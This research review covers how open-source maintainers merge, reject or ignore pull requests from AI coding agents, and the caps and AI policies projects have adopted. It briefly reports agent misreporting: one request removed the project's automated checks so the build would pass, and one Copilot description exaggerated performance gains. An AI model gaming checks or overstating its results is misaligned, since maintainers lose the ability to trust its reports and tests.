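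Such merges aren't necessarily careless, since the operator may have read the code in an editor before opening the request, which leaves no trace on GitHub. But if the operator had already decided to accept the code by then, the merge rate mostly measures how often operators submit work they don't intend to keep.

Visible human review of agent requests is uncommon. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that humans took part in reviewing 15.9% of agent requests in AIDev's popular repositories. The rest had no recorded review or only reviews by agents. Russo found that projects merged agent requests within two minutes, with no review or comment, about three times as often as human ones.

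The amount of help also differs by agent. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged requests and checked whether the agent had revised its work after feedback or a reviewer had added commits. They found one or the other in 29 of 49 Copilot requests, 25 of 107 from Devin, and one of 167 from Codex. Merge rates don't distinguish between a Copilot merge, which is often joint work, and a Codex merge, which is usually one developer's approval of code they had asked for.

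Rejection counts are also distorted, because Devin closes its own requests after about a week without activity. It closed 37 of the 101 rejected Devin fixes with a standard message about inactivity, and no person had written anything in 26 of those threads. In cal.com request 21556, for example, Devin changed how the availability page looks up data and stored the results for an hour. Nobody commented, and after nearly nine days Devin posted the inactivity message and the request closed one second later.

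Leaving out these 37 closures would raise Devin's merge rate from 30% to 41%. The higher rate may overstate Devin's success, since a pull request that nobody answers for a week hasn't succeeded, but it isn't clear that anyone judged the code.

### The approval funnel

Qi and colleagues compared agents with people more directly, using pull requests opened in the first half of 2025 in five repositories that received many from both: airbyte, cal.com, crewAI, liam and onlook. After removing bots and AI-written pull requests from the human group, they had 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all by Devin, and 953 by people. They followed each group through the steps to a merge. "Approval" here means a formal approval from an account other than the author's.

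| Step | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone else approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

A request can reach the official code with or without an approval, so the overall rate is the sum of two products:

- Agents: 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.12 = 0.33 + 0.08 = 0.41
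- People: 0.53 × 0.96 + 0.47 × 0.61 = 0.51 + 0.29 = 0.80

Once approved, pull requests from agents and people were merged equally often. The 39-point gap in merge rates arose because reviewers approved agent requests less often and because many human requests were merged without approval. In 88% of those unapproved merges, the person who opened the request also merged it. Devin can't do this because it uses a bot account.

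Changing one rate at a time shows roughly how much each contributes to the gap. If agents had the human approval rate but still got only 12% of their unapproved requests merged, their overall merge rate would rise from 41% to 56%. If their approval rate stayed the same but projects merged their unapproved requests at the human rate of 61%, it would rise to 73%. Most of the gap therefore depends on who has permission to merge. But this is only arithmetic, and giving Devin that permission wouldn't make its unapproved changes as welcome as those of the maintainers who have it now.

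In airbyte, reviewers approved 72 of 169 agent requests but only 17 of 162 human ones. People merged 63 of the 72 approved agent requests. The project still merged 152 of the human requests, because their authors merged 136 of the 145 unapproved ones themselves. The higher merge rate for human requests is as consistent with a team that trusts its members to merge without asking as with a strong preference for human code.

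CrewAI's reviewers, by contrast, approved 205 of 284 pull requests from humans but only 31 of 283 from agents. In request 2799, Devin deleted two lines, saying they duplicated a tool's results in the text sent to a language model. A maintainer's account posted a comment beginning "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents", but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer opened request 2964 to delete the same two lines. Another contributor approved it after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

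The code was identical, so its quality can't explain the different outcomes. Who submitted the code may have made the difference, though the timing may also have helped, or the developer may have asked a colleague to review it. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern for crewAI's other two agent performance fixes, where a human author later merged the same deletion that had stalled under a bot account.

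The CrewAI data also show that the first row of the table overstates human attention. The automated comment counts as a review because it came from a maintainer's account. It appeared on 220 of CrewAI's 283 agent pull requests, and on 162 of those it was the only comment from anyone but the author.

Someone other than the author merged 39% of agent pull requests and 35% of human ones. Some people merged their own requests within minutes, before anyone else could, so these similar rates don't show that maintainers treated the two groups alike. Approvals are better evidence of a difference in treatment. Agents' odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of no approval) were about a quarter of the human odds, even after Qi and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the repository and the author's formal relationship to it. A separate comparison of 358 closed performance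 fixes, drawn from more repositories, found much the same figures: projects merged 40% of agent fixes and 79% of human ones, but about 95% of the approved fixes in each group.

### A repository's history with agents

The funnel compares agents with people. To compare agent fixes with one another, Qi and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a merge change with each factor while the other factors stay the same. They added the factors to the model in groups. If a new group makes the model fit the real outcomes much better, that group contains information that the earlier ones lacked.

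They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is zero for a model that gives every fix the same chance and rises as predictions improve. Only the increases matter here, because a pseudo-R² isn't the percentage of decisions explained.

| Factors in the model | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Cause of the slowness, tests, attached measurement, size, review by others, stars | 0.053 |
| Adding the agent and the style of its description | 0.119 |
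| Adding the shape of the patch, including its share of deleted lines | 0.144 |
| Adding signs of new machinery, such as an extra file | 0.145 |
| Adding the repository's history with agents | 0.232 |

The largest increase came from the repository's history, mainly the share of other agent pull requests it had merged before the fix arrived. Projects merged 33% of the new fixes where that share was 40% or less, 57% in the middle band, and 84% where it was above about 90%.

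In the full model, the odds of acceptance were 13.7 times as high in a repository that had merged all of its agent requests as in one that had merged none (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 30). Most real comparisons span a narrower range. For example, if a fix has a 50% chance of being merged in a repository that had merged 40% of its agent requests, the model predicts about a 79% chance for an otherwise identical fix in a repository that had merged 90%.

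Merge rates followed a similar pattern when grouped by how many of the particular agent's earlier requests the repository had merged. Projects merged 37% of fixes from agents they had never dealt with, and 31% from agents whose work they had seen but never merged. The rate was 51% after one to four merges, 58% after five to 19, and 70% after 20 or more.

The evidence in the request seemed to matter little compared with these differences. Agents had changed tests in 35% of merged fixes and 37% of rejected ones. Whether the tests checked speed or only correct behaviour made no detectable difference. Projects merged 51% of fixes with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those with no test changes. Measurements were slightly more common in rejected fixes (20%) than in merged ones (15%), but this association disappeared in the full model, which compares fixes by the same agent.

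Description style shows the same effect more clearly. Rejected fixes had a median description of 271 words, against 97 for merged ones, and more bullet points, bold text and promotional language. The gap in length comes mostly from differences between agents, so it isn't evidence that maintainers dislike wordy descriptions. Codex, whose fixes projects accept most often, writes about 40 words, while Copilot and Devin write 250 to 400. Within each of the three agents, length didn't differ between merged and rejected fixes. A few small style differences remained, such as one extra heading in rejected Copilot requests, and the automatic footer that some agents add was still associated with the outcome.

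In this study, adding a test or a benchmark figure, in the form agents supplied them in 2025, didn't noticeably improve a fix's chances of being merged. This doesn't prove that maintainers ignore evidence. The study could have missed a small effect, and many operators merged their own agent's work and may not have needed persuading.

Much earlier research on human contributors had reached a similar conclusion about the importance of standing. *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) studied 659,501 pull requests. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, a contributor's earlier interaction with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

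A person who has worked with a project for a year may have learnt its conventions and can be expected to answer questions about old changes, but an agent with 20 merges in a repository may have learnt nothing from them. The people there have found the agent useful or have got used to merging its work. The count also rises just because a project is busy. Qi and colleagues therefore treat the track record as a measure of history rather than trust.

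A very high past merge rate partly reflects developers merging their own requests. Repositories that merged over 91% of their agent requests, counting later decisions as well, accepted 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those merges had no review from another account. If the same developer opens and merges every request, the past merge rate mainly reflects how often that developer completes their own work.

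That can't be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appears for Copilot, which never merges its own requests. Among Copilot fixes that people merged or rejected without comment, the merged ones came from repositories that merged about 77% of agent requests on average, and the rejected ones from repositories that merged 45%. In jirihofman/portfolio, which had merged seven of its eight other closed agent requests, the owner merged a Copilot fix without comment after 18 minutes. In bryanedds/Nu, which had merged two of its 14 others and none by Copilot, a fix with a description of the same length and layout was closed without comment after a week. The patches were quite different, so the repositories' history may not be the only reason for the different outcomes. Even with Copilot, the person who merges a change may be the one who asked for it.

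*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) offers some support from security work, where pull requests from people with a stronger history of merged contributions were far more likely to be merged. Being a first-time contributor also raised the odds of a merge, by a factor of 4.27. First-time contributors have no such history, so the two effects work against each other for them, and we can't tell from the odds ratio alone whether newcomers did better or worse overall.

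Russo also found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests took to close, even after controlling for the agent, the change and visible features of the project. In 280 repositories with both agent and human pull requests, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. An approximate measure of the role of the developer who launched the agent explained little of this difference. Projects evidently differ in how they handle agents, in ways that nobody has yet measured well.

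Merge rates don't seem to depend on a repository's popularity itself. In the first stage of Qi and colleagues' model, more stars went with fewer merges, but the effect of stars disappeared once the model included the repository's earlier merge rate.

### Deleted lines

Only one measured property of the patch stayed clearly associated with acceptance when the researchers compared fixes by the same agent and fixes in the same repository. This was the deleted-line share:

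deleted-line share = deleted lines ÷ (added lines + deleted lines)

The score is the number of deleted lines divided by the total number of lines added or deleted. A patch that rewrites existing code in place scores about 0.5, and one that only adds code scores 0. Devin's getSlots change at cal.com added 86 lines, including its test, and deleted 24, so it scores 24 ÷ 110, or 0.22.

Merged fixes had a higher share of deleted lines than rejected ones (0.26 against 0.15). This was also true separately for Copilot (0.20 against 0.10), Codex (0.33 against 0.21) and Devin (0.28 against 0.20). In the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes, the merged ones had the higher share in 50 and the lower in 23, with one tie. In the full model, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of deleted lines multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.3, roughly the same as a ten-point increase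 in the repository's past merge rate.

Two Codex fixes, both affecting several files, illustrate the difference. In request 2260 to protoactor-dotnet, a C# library for programs that run many tasks at once, Codex replaced separate random-number generators with a single shared one. The fix added 32 lines and deleted 30 across 16 files, a deletion share of 0.48. The developer who had opened the request merged it after eight minutes. In request 235 to nuxtcommerce, an online shop template, Codex added rules for storing the results of page and product requests, and a new file that wrapped the existing product query in a cache. This fix added 48 lines and deleted nine, a deletion share of 0.16. The project's owner, who had also opened the request, closed it after four days without comment.

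A likely reason for the preference is that replacing code leaves maintainers with about as much to maintain as before. A new cache may be just as fast, but somebody has to understand when its contents go out of date. The two examples fit this explanation, but each developer was deciding on work from their own agent, so neither example shows how a maintainer judges a stranger's patch.

The preference also depended on the project. In the middle band, where repositories seem to decide case by case, the deleted-line share strongly distinguished merged fixes from rejected ones. In repositories that had merged 40% or less of their agent requests, it had no detectable relationship with merging, perhaps because those projects were rejecting agent requests more or less regardless of the patch.

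Fixes that needed coordinated changes in several files showed a similar pattern. Projects building programming languages, big-data systems and build tools merged 37% of these wide-reaching fixes and 56% of narrower ones. Content-management projects, software libraries and server software merged both kinds at nearly the same rate, about 70% of wide-reaching fixes and 67% of narrower ones. The researchers warn that these subgroup results are exploratory.

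Counting deleted lines is a crude way to detect unnecessary complexity, and the other simple measures were no better. Flags for adding a new production file, changing several files for one purpose or introducing a shared component barely improved the model. Qi and colleagues therefore asked a judge to compare 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. For each pair, the judge saw the titles, descriptions, file lists and code excerpts in random order, without the outcomes, and chose the fix it would merge.

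The judge picked the fix that the project had merged in 33 of the 40 pairs, where guessing would average 20. Always choosing the fix with the higher share of deleted lines would have been right in 24 pairs, and always choosing the smaller fix in 23. The judge rated the rejected fix as adding more machinery in 25 pairs and the merged fix in nine. It rated the merged fix as easier to read and trust in 31 pairs, and rated the rejected fix's description as exaggerated twice as often as the merged fix's.

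One pair came from a project that improves the graphics of the game Skyrim. Copilot's merged fix added seven lines and deleted six to make the program update an overlay's position only when the overlay was visible. Its rejected fix added 123 lines and deleted 40 across ten files to keep copies of the game's internal data. The judge objected that those copies could go out of date and that nobody had measured the claimed saving.

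This result suggests that the patch contains more information about whether it will be merged than the regression could find. But the judge was a language model, Claude Opus, rather than a maintainer, and it may have seen some of these public requests and their outcomes during training. It also read the final version of each fix. In merged cases, that version may include improvements reviewers had asked for, making the fix look better than it did when first submitted. Even if the judge can tell which patch was rejected, the maintainers may not have rejected it for the reasons the judge gives.

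All of these findings, from the repository's merge rate to the deleted lines, are associations. Nobody has tested whether an agent would get more changes merged by deleting more code, and the problems that agents can fix by replacing a few lines may just be easier. Qi and colleagues propose testing this by sending the same project, with its maintainers' consent, two versions of one optimisation, one that replaces existing code and one that adds to it.

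## The reasons maintainers give, and how often they give none

A repository's past merge rate can help predict a maintainer's decision but doesn't explain it. The most direct evidence of the reason is what people write when they close a pull request, and several research teams have read hundreds of closed threads to find it. In most of their samples, the largest group is requests closed without an explanation.

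### How researchers identify a reason

The usual method starts with a random sample of rejected requests. Two people independently read each thread and label it with the main reason for the rejection. They may begin with a list of reasons from earlier research, and they add a label when none fits. They then discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to settle them.

Most teams report how well the two readers agreed, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

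κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each reader used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, report a kappa of 0.605 between two readers of 306 rejected bug fixes. The readers disagreed on 93 fixes and agreed on about 70%, and the kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 23% by chance. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, started with a kappa of 0.55 after 50 requests. They discussed the disagreements, added a group of labels for agents' own conduct, and reached 0.91 over the first 100 requests.

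A high kappa means that two researchers read the threads the same way. Both could still have missed the maintainer's real reason, since they worked from the public record and didn't ask the maintainer. Even a stated reason may be only the one easiest to defend in public.

### Closed without a word

Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the 480 rejected performance fixes they studied. In 37% of the rejections, someone closed the request within 24 hours and no human commented.

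One of these was request 127 to brahmkshatriya/echo, a music app. Copilot had changed 57 lines so that the app would show stored lyrics immediately and load fresh ones in the background. The request closed 17 hours later with no review or comment. The owner may have tried the change and found a bug, may not have wanted the feature, or may never accept work from agents, but the record doesn't show which.

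A thread without comments still shows when the request closed, whether the automated tests passed and whether anyone left a formal review. It often shows who closed the request too, although an automatic closure can make that record misleading. But it can't show whether anybody read the code. A long discussion doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot request to Microsoft's Aspire project that closed unmerged after extensive discussion, several commits and repeated test runs.

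Pull requests from people also often end without an explanation. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) sampled 109 rejected requests from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. They found no explanation for 69.0% of the agents' requests and 62.4% of the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 354 abandoned requests in which most contributors had left without explaining why.

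Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 83% of rejected requests from Codex and Cursor and 81% from Copilot, but only 50% from Devin and Claude Code. Devin's figure is lower mostly because of the labels, which put another 32% of its rejections under "inactive", largely because Devin closes its own neglected requests. Adding these to the unexplained ones brings Devin to 82%, about the same as Codex, Cursor and Copilot.

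Some unexplained rejections probably come from developers discarding their own agents' work. Nakashima and colleagues noticed that when a rejection had no explanation, the person who opened the pull request had often closed it too, sometimes on the same day. Someone who asks Codex for a fix, dislikes the result and closes the request has nobody to explain the decision to. This can't explain every case, because Claude Code also works from its user's account, yet half of its rejections came with an explanation.

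### What people say when they explain

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests from five agents and classified 562, because the other 38 had disappeared by the time they read them. The largest group, 228 requests, had received no meaningful attention from a person. The researchers call this abandonment by reviewers, though some of these requests may never have had a reviewer.

Of all 600 requests in the paper, 38% were abandoned. Another 142 (23%) duplicated work in other requests. Builds or tests had failed in 99 (17%), and 34 changes were incorrect or incomplete. Maintainers said they didn't want the feature in only 24 (4%).

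Many requests were rejected as duplicates, so a rejection is not necessarily a judgment of the code. In one case, a maintainer closed a request because a newer one had combined all the related changes. The work may well have reached the official version anyway, as it often did when Dependabot replaced one update with another. Agents also make it easy to attempt the same task several times and keep the best result, in which case every discarded attempt counts as a rejection.

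Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 closed requests, of which 353 were rejections. They attributed 35.7% of the rejections to a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a change that a reviewer said didn't work. Another 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, including duplicates, inactivity and requests opened only as a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. That share would probably have been higher if the researchers hadn't first removed requests that only bots had reviewed.

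Abujadallah and colleagues studied bug fixes partly because people are less likely to disagree about whether a bug needs fixing than about whether a feature is worth having. They still found no clear reason for 151 of the 306 rejected fixes, or 49.3%. Inactivity accounted for 17.3%, and 5.9% had been superseded. In another 7.5%, the agent had failed, for instance because its session died before it could answer a developer. Only 6.9% failed the project's automated checks, and 5.6% were functionally wrong or incomplete.

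Reviewers explained rejections somewhat more often when the changes involved security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* found no explanation for 38.8% of 219 rejected security changes. The next most common reasons were inactivity (12.3%) and bugs or broken interfaces (10.5%). Reviewers explicitly said that they distrusted code written by AI in four requests (1.8%).

No reason that Qi and colleagues could identify explained a large share of the 480 rejected performance fixes. Inactivity accounted for 9% and incorrect or harmful changes for 8%. Maintainers disliked the design in 6%, doubted the benefit in another 6%, and had a replacement in 5%. They asked for a measurement in only 13 threads. In one, the Skyrim graphics request with the stored copies of game data, a reviewer asked what the change would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller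 than it had first described, and the request closed four hours after it opened.

### Reasons found only among agents' requests

Nakashima and colleagues found seven categories of rejection that appeared only among the agents' requests, not the human ones. Some requests were too large, added no value, were more complex than necessary, needed information the agent couldn't reach, or had been postponed. One request was rejected because the owner had no confidence in AI-generated code. The seventh category, "not sure", was for threads with comments that the researchers couldn't interpret, so it isn't a maintainer's reason.

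The list is weak evidence of problems specific to agents, because its seven categories together cover only 28 of the 545 agent requests, and two of them rest on a single request each. There were also five times as many agent requests as human ones, so a rare reason was more likely to turn up among them. Eight agent requests, or 1.5%, were rejected as too large. If human requests were rejected for their size just as often, a random sample of 109 would contain no such case about one time in five. A reason as rare as those found in a single agent request would be missing from such a sample about four times in five.

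The difference was larger for design, which reviewers criticised more often in human requests (six of 109) than in agents' requests (five of 545). Agents' designs may not have been any better. Reviewers might put more effort into explaining a design problem to a colleague, who can remember the advice, than to an agent, whose work is easy to throw away.

In the single case of open distrust, a project owner criticised changes that Claude Code had generated, promised to "name and shame such contributions", and added a label reading SLOP.

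### What the gitbutler maintainer knew

GitButler is a program for managing changes in Git. Its branch list shows a card for each branch, and each card made two calls to look up the user's name and email address in Git's settings. The results would almost always be the same, so a project with many branches repeated a lot of work.

In pull request 10222, Copilot added a service that cached these settings for 30 seconds and edited four other files to use it. The change affected 188 lines of production code, only 13 of them deletions. Copilot also wrote a test that read the user's name twice and checked that only one call reached the underlying settings.

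A GitButler maintainer closed Copilot's pull request within 90 minutes, explaining that "the query system has caching built in" and could perhaps hold these values while the page was open. Accepting the request would have given the project a second cache to maintain.

The test couldn't have revealed this problem, because it checked whether the new cache worked, and the maintainer objected that the project didn't need it. A more thorough agent might have found the existing query system in the code. But the maintainer's preference for using it here may not have been written down until the maintainer closed the pull request.

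In another case, the missing knowledge was about how people used the program. Copilot proposed that plengauer/Thoth wait to load some large monitoring libraries until it received its first INIT command. According to the description, loading time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer answered that "there is always an INIT". Even if the measurement was accurate, the saving was worthless because every session would load the libraries anyway.

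Both maintainers wrote only a sentence or two, but a later contributor could learn more from those sentences than from the rejections alone. If the maintainers had closed the requests without comment, a researcher would have seen two tidy optimisations with no visible fault.

### Requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, looked for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop, rather than starting with a list of known agents. AI slop is the common name for low-value generated contributions that the sender has checked little or not at all.

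Maintainers often rename such requests or label them, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for titles and labels containing terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". They found 1,959 matches and removed 173 unrelated to AI slop, which left 1,786 requests in 76 repositories. More than 1,000 accounts had opened these requests, and most had opened only one.

The first of these pull requests dates from July 2024. Contributors opened 62 in January 2026, 342 in May and 335 in July, the last month of the study. Part of the rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". Projects that reject such requests without using any of the search terms don't appear in the data. Two projects received 42% of the requests, Hugging Face's AI model library transformers and click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs.

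Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. Half of the unmerged ones closed within about six and a half hours. Maintainers had marked these requests as worthless, so the merge rate is low almost by definition and doesn't show how AI-assisted contributions fare in general.

The flagged requests were ordinary in size. The median request contained one commit, changed two files, added 33 lines and deleted two. Raskin and colleagues note that a large study of pull requests from before AI coding tools found the same median numbers of commits and files. Two-thirds of the flagged requests referred to an issue in the project's list, so a filter that accepted any small change linked to an issue would let many of them through. But they were mostly new code, with additions making up 93% of the changed lines in the median request.

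Only 13.9% of the senders disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Some of the others may not have used AI, since the flag reflects a maintainer's judgement and a careless beginner can write code that looks generated. Only 4.1% of the senders objected to the flag or the closure, but people who open one request and never return are unlikely to argue.

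Raskin and colleagues allowed each request to have several reasons. Maintainers mentioned a failed build in 42 cases and missing proof of testing in 67, both of which were easy to verify. They called 92 changes pointless and closed 76 requests as duplicates. In 122 cases, a maintainer said that part of the change made no sense. One request to uptime-kuma, a monitoring tool, removed the configuration of the project's automated checks so that the build would pass.

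Other reasons concerned the sender more than the code. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy 141 times and the sender's profile 82 times, for instance when a new account had opened many requests in a short period. In 117 cases the only reason they gave was that the request looked AI-generated, which the researchers labeled "looks AI to me". Bots gave that reason another 54 times.

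The paper says that most of the requests received no reason, but its table lists only 439 of 1,779 as unexplained, or 25%. That count may be too low, because all the reasons in the table add up to fewer than 1,779, even though one request could have several. All but 100 of the 439 came from transformers and click. An unexplained rejection can still be clear, as when a maintainer renames a request "slop" and adds nothing else.

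### Comparing the studies

The table regroups each study's labels under five headings. Faults in the code include failed tests and changes that were wrong, incomplete or badly made. Poor fit means the project considered the change unwanted, pointless, too large or badly designed for its needs. Faults of process include duplicates, inactivity, experiments, breaches of project rules, and agents that stopped working. The last column includes threads with comments that the researchers couldn't interpret.

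| Study | Rejections classified | Fault in the code | Poor fit with the project | Fault of process | Distrust of the sender | Silence or no clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues: all tasks | 562 | 25% | 4% | 30% | – | 41% |
| Peralta and colleagues: all tasks | 353 | 36% | – | 31% | – | 33% |
| Nakashima and colleagues: agents, all tasks | 545 | 1% | 4% | 24% | 0.2% | 70% |
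| Nakashima and colleagues: people, all tasks | 109 | 1% | 8% | 28% | 0% | 62% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues: bug fixes | 306 | 14% | 4% | 33% | – | 49% |
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | 219 | 18% | 14% | 22% | 2% | 44% |
| Qi and colleagues: performance fixes | 480 | at least 8% | at least 12% | at least 14% | – | 61% |
| Raskin and colleagues: flagged as slop | 1,779 | 23% | 10% | 26% | 16% | 25% |

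A dash means the study reported no such category. Because one request could have several reasons, the last row gives shares of all recorded reasons, from maintainers and bots combined.

Averaging the columns would be a mistake, because the researchers looked at different evidence. The share of faults in the code runs from 1% to 36% across three studies, even though all three sampled general agent requests from AIDev. Suppose a request fails its tests and somebody closes it without comment. Peralta and colleagues counted failing tests as a sign that the agent had failed, so they could put this request under faults in the code. Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the discussion, so they would record it as unexplained.

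When a maintainer closes a pull request without giving a reason, it can be wrong to assume that failing tests were the cause. The maintainer may have closed it because nobody wanted the feature, and the tests may have been failing before the agent changed anything. But ignoring the test results would hide many rejections that had an obvious technical cause.

Automatic closures cause a similar problem. Ehsani and colleagues grouped them with requests that nobody had reviewed, while most of the other studies treated inactivity as a separate reason. The studies also define stated reasons differently. Ehsani and colleagues classified a maintainer's complaint that there was "a LOT to review" under unwanted features, whereas Nakashima and colleagues had a separate category for requests that were too large.

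The samples also represent different populations. Nakashima and colleagues took 109 rejections from each agent, which was all of Claude Code's but only a small part of Codex's roughly 3,000. Weighting the agents by their number of rejections would raise the unexplained share from 69% to about 72%. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) also examined rejected bug fixes, 326 of them from five agents, and attributed 18.1% to failed tests and 9.2% to inactivity. Abujadallah and colleagues found almost the reverse, with 6.9% for failed tests and 17.3% for inactivity.

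Pooling the samples wouldn't solve this, because most of them come from the same AIDev repositories and could include some of the same requests. The slop study can't show how common distrust is on average either, because it selected requests that maintainers had already condemned as AI-generated. Distrust may be more common in ordinary rejections than the table's 0.2% and 2%, because a maintainer who doesn't trust the sender has little reason to write a reply.

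Peralta and colleagues recommend that evaluations treat unexplained rejections separately or leave them out, instead of counting them as errors by the agent. But leaving them out could bias the sample, because the pull requests that somebody thought worth answering may differ from those closed without explanation.

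## Review load and the rules projects have adopted

Explaining a rejection takes time, and many maintainers have less time for each pull request than they used to. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and that the monthly figure has since passed 90 million. These figures count only merges, so they don't show how many unwanted requests maintainers receive. Maintainers complain because, as the same post describes, anyone can now open a pull request in seconds, but reviewing one still takes a person about as long as before.

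Until recently, the effort needed to write a patch limited the number of patches that maintainers received. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls that effort a natural gating mechanism. Maintainers could also take it as a sign of commitment, since someone who had spent a week learning the code would probably stay to answer questions. But an agent can now produce a similar-looking patch from a one-line prompt.

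Older bots mostly interrupted maintainers, but an agent may send hundreds of lines that somebody has to understand. Under the policy of webpack, a tool that packages code for websites, unreviewed language-model output counts as an "extractive contribution" because it takes work from the maintainers who must read it. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported a heavier review burden, which they blamed on larger and more numerous pull requests, poor quality, pressure to produce more, and authors who didn't look after their changes.

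### Apache DataFusion in late 2026

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine that other software uses to search and analyse data. In early 2026, its maintainers told the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project, that their guidelines for AI-assisted work seemed to be working well and that they were seeing fewer "AI dumps".

Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests by the summer and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first request more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted more than 500 across GitHub.

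Andrew Lamb, a DataFusion maintainer, had always felt that anyone who made the effort to contribute deserved a review. He gave this up when requests arrived faster than the maintainers could handle them. He thinks most of the new ones almost certainly came from short prompts, with little or no human checking. He infers this from how the accounts behaved, and nobody could have paid much attention to 500 requests, but he notes that people also write correct code that solves the wrong problem.

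The project made four changes:

- It limited contributors without write access (permission to change the official code) to three open requests at a time, not counting drafts.
- It asked agents to open requests only with meaningful human oversight, and closed unsupervised ones sooner.
- It used a script to label "prolific authors", and closed their requests if they left review comments unanswered or pasted in unedited replies from an agent.
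- It moved most testing of outside changes to the contributors' own copies of the repository, which use the contributors' allowance of computing time.

The last change had the clearest result. Before it, test jobs sometimes waited more than seven hours to start. Afterward, the time to run the tests fell back to minutes.

Lamb wrote on 1 December that the backlog of open requests was still growing and that he didn't expect this to change. The cap limits each account, not the total, so 200 accounts with three requests each could still leave 600 open. The backlog might have grown faster without the new rules, but Lamb doesn't report how many requests the project closed, so we can't tell how much the rules helped.

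Lamb also began to re-review requests that others had approved, because some maintainers seemed to be relying entirely on an agent's approval. He asked one author to read the agent's long comments and put them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another change began with more than 1,200 lines of tests and code, and the project merged a version with 191.

In a third case, several contributors each sent a patch that made DataFusion handle one more kind of subquery, a query nested inside another. Each patch added a special case and introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped the series and started work on a general design. A reviewer who looked at only one of the patches could easily have missed the need for that design.

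Apache DataFusion's contributor guide, which still contained the cap in November 2026, asks senders to do more of the checking themselves. They should look for an existing pull request on the same issue and, if they find one, explain why they are opening another. Performance changes should generally come with benchmark results, and the gain should be noticeable in real use and large enough to justify the added complexity.

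### Caps on open requests

DataFusion's cap uses a feature that GitHub introduced in June. According to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), a user who reaches the limit can't open another pull request until one is closed or merged. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that a user's agent opens count towards that user's limit. In August, GitHub let organisations apply one limit to all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

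Projects can set the limit on open pull requests per user anywhere from 1 to 1,000, and their choices reflect different worries. MapServer, which publishes maps online, chose three because agents were sending requests its maintainer was unwilling to review (Rouault, 2026, *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*). GRASS, a program for analysing geographical data, chose 20. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) wanted to prevent a flood of requests from a single account without disturbing regular collaborators.

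SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, set its limit at seven open pull requests per contributor because some of its regular contributors had several open. In *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, Evgeni later said that he knew of no harm from the limit and no significant benefit either. He suspected that a tighter limit would have more effect, but said that a limit of one had made him feel unwelcome in another project.

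GitHub's post quotes happier users, including a maintainer of AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, who said the cap had made the team want to review requests again. GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature, so they aren't a fair sample, but they describe a benefit that backlog size wouldn't show.

Caps work best against people who send many requests to one project. They do little about accounts that open a single request and never return, which made up most of the accounts in the AI slop study. GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one repository also doesn't stop somebody from sending a request to each of several hundred repositories, and says it is exploring controls that would work across them.

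### Policies on AI use

Many projects have also written rules about how contributors may use AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found such policies in 245, or about 12%. They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and classified all 281 by hand.

| What the policy says | Share of 281 policies |
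|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
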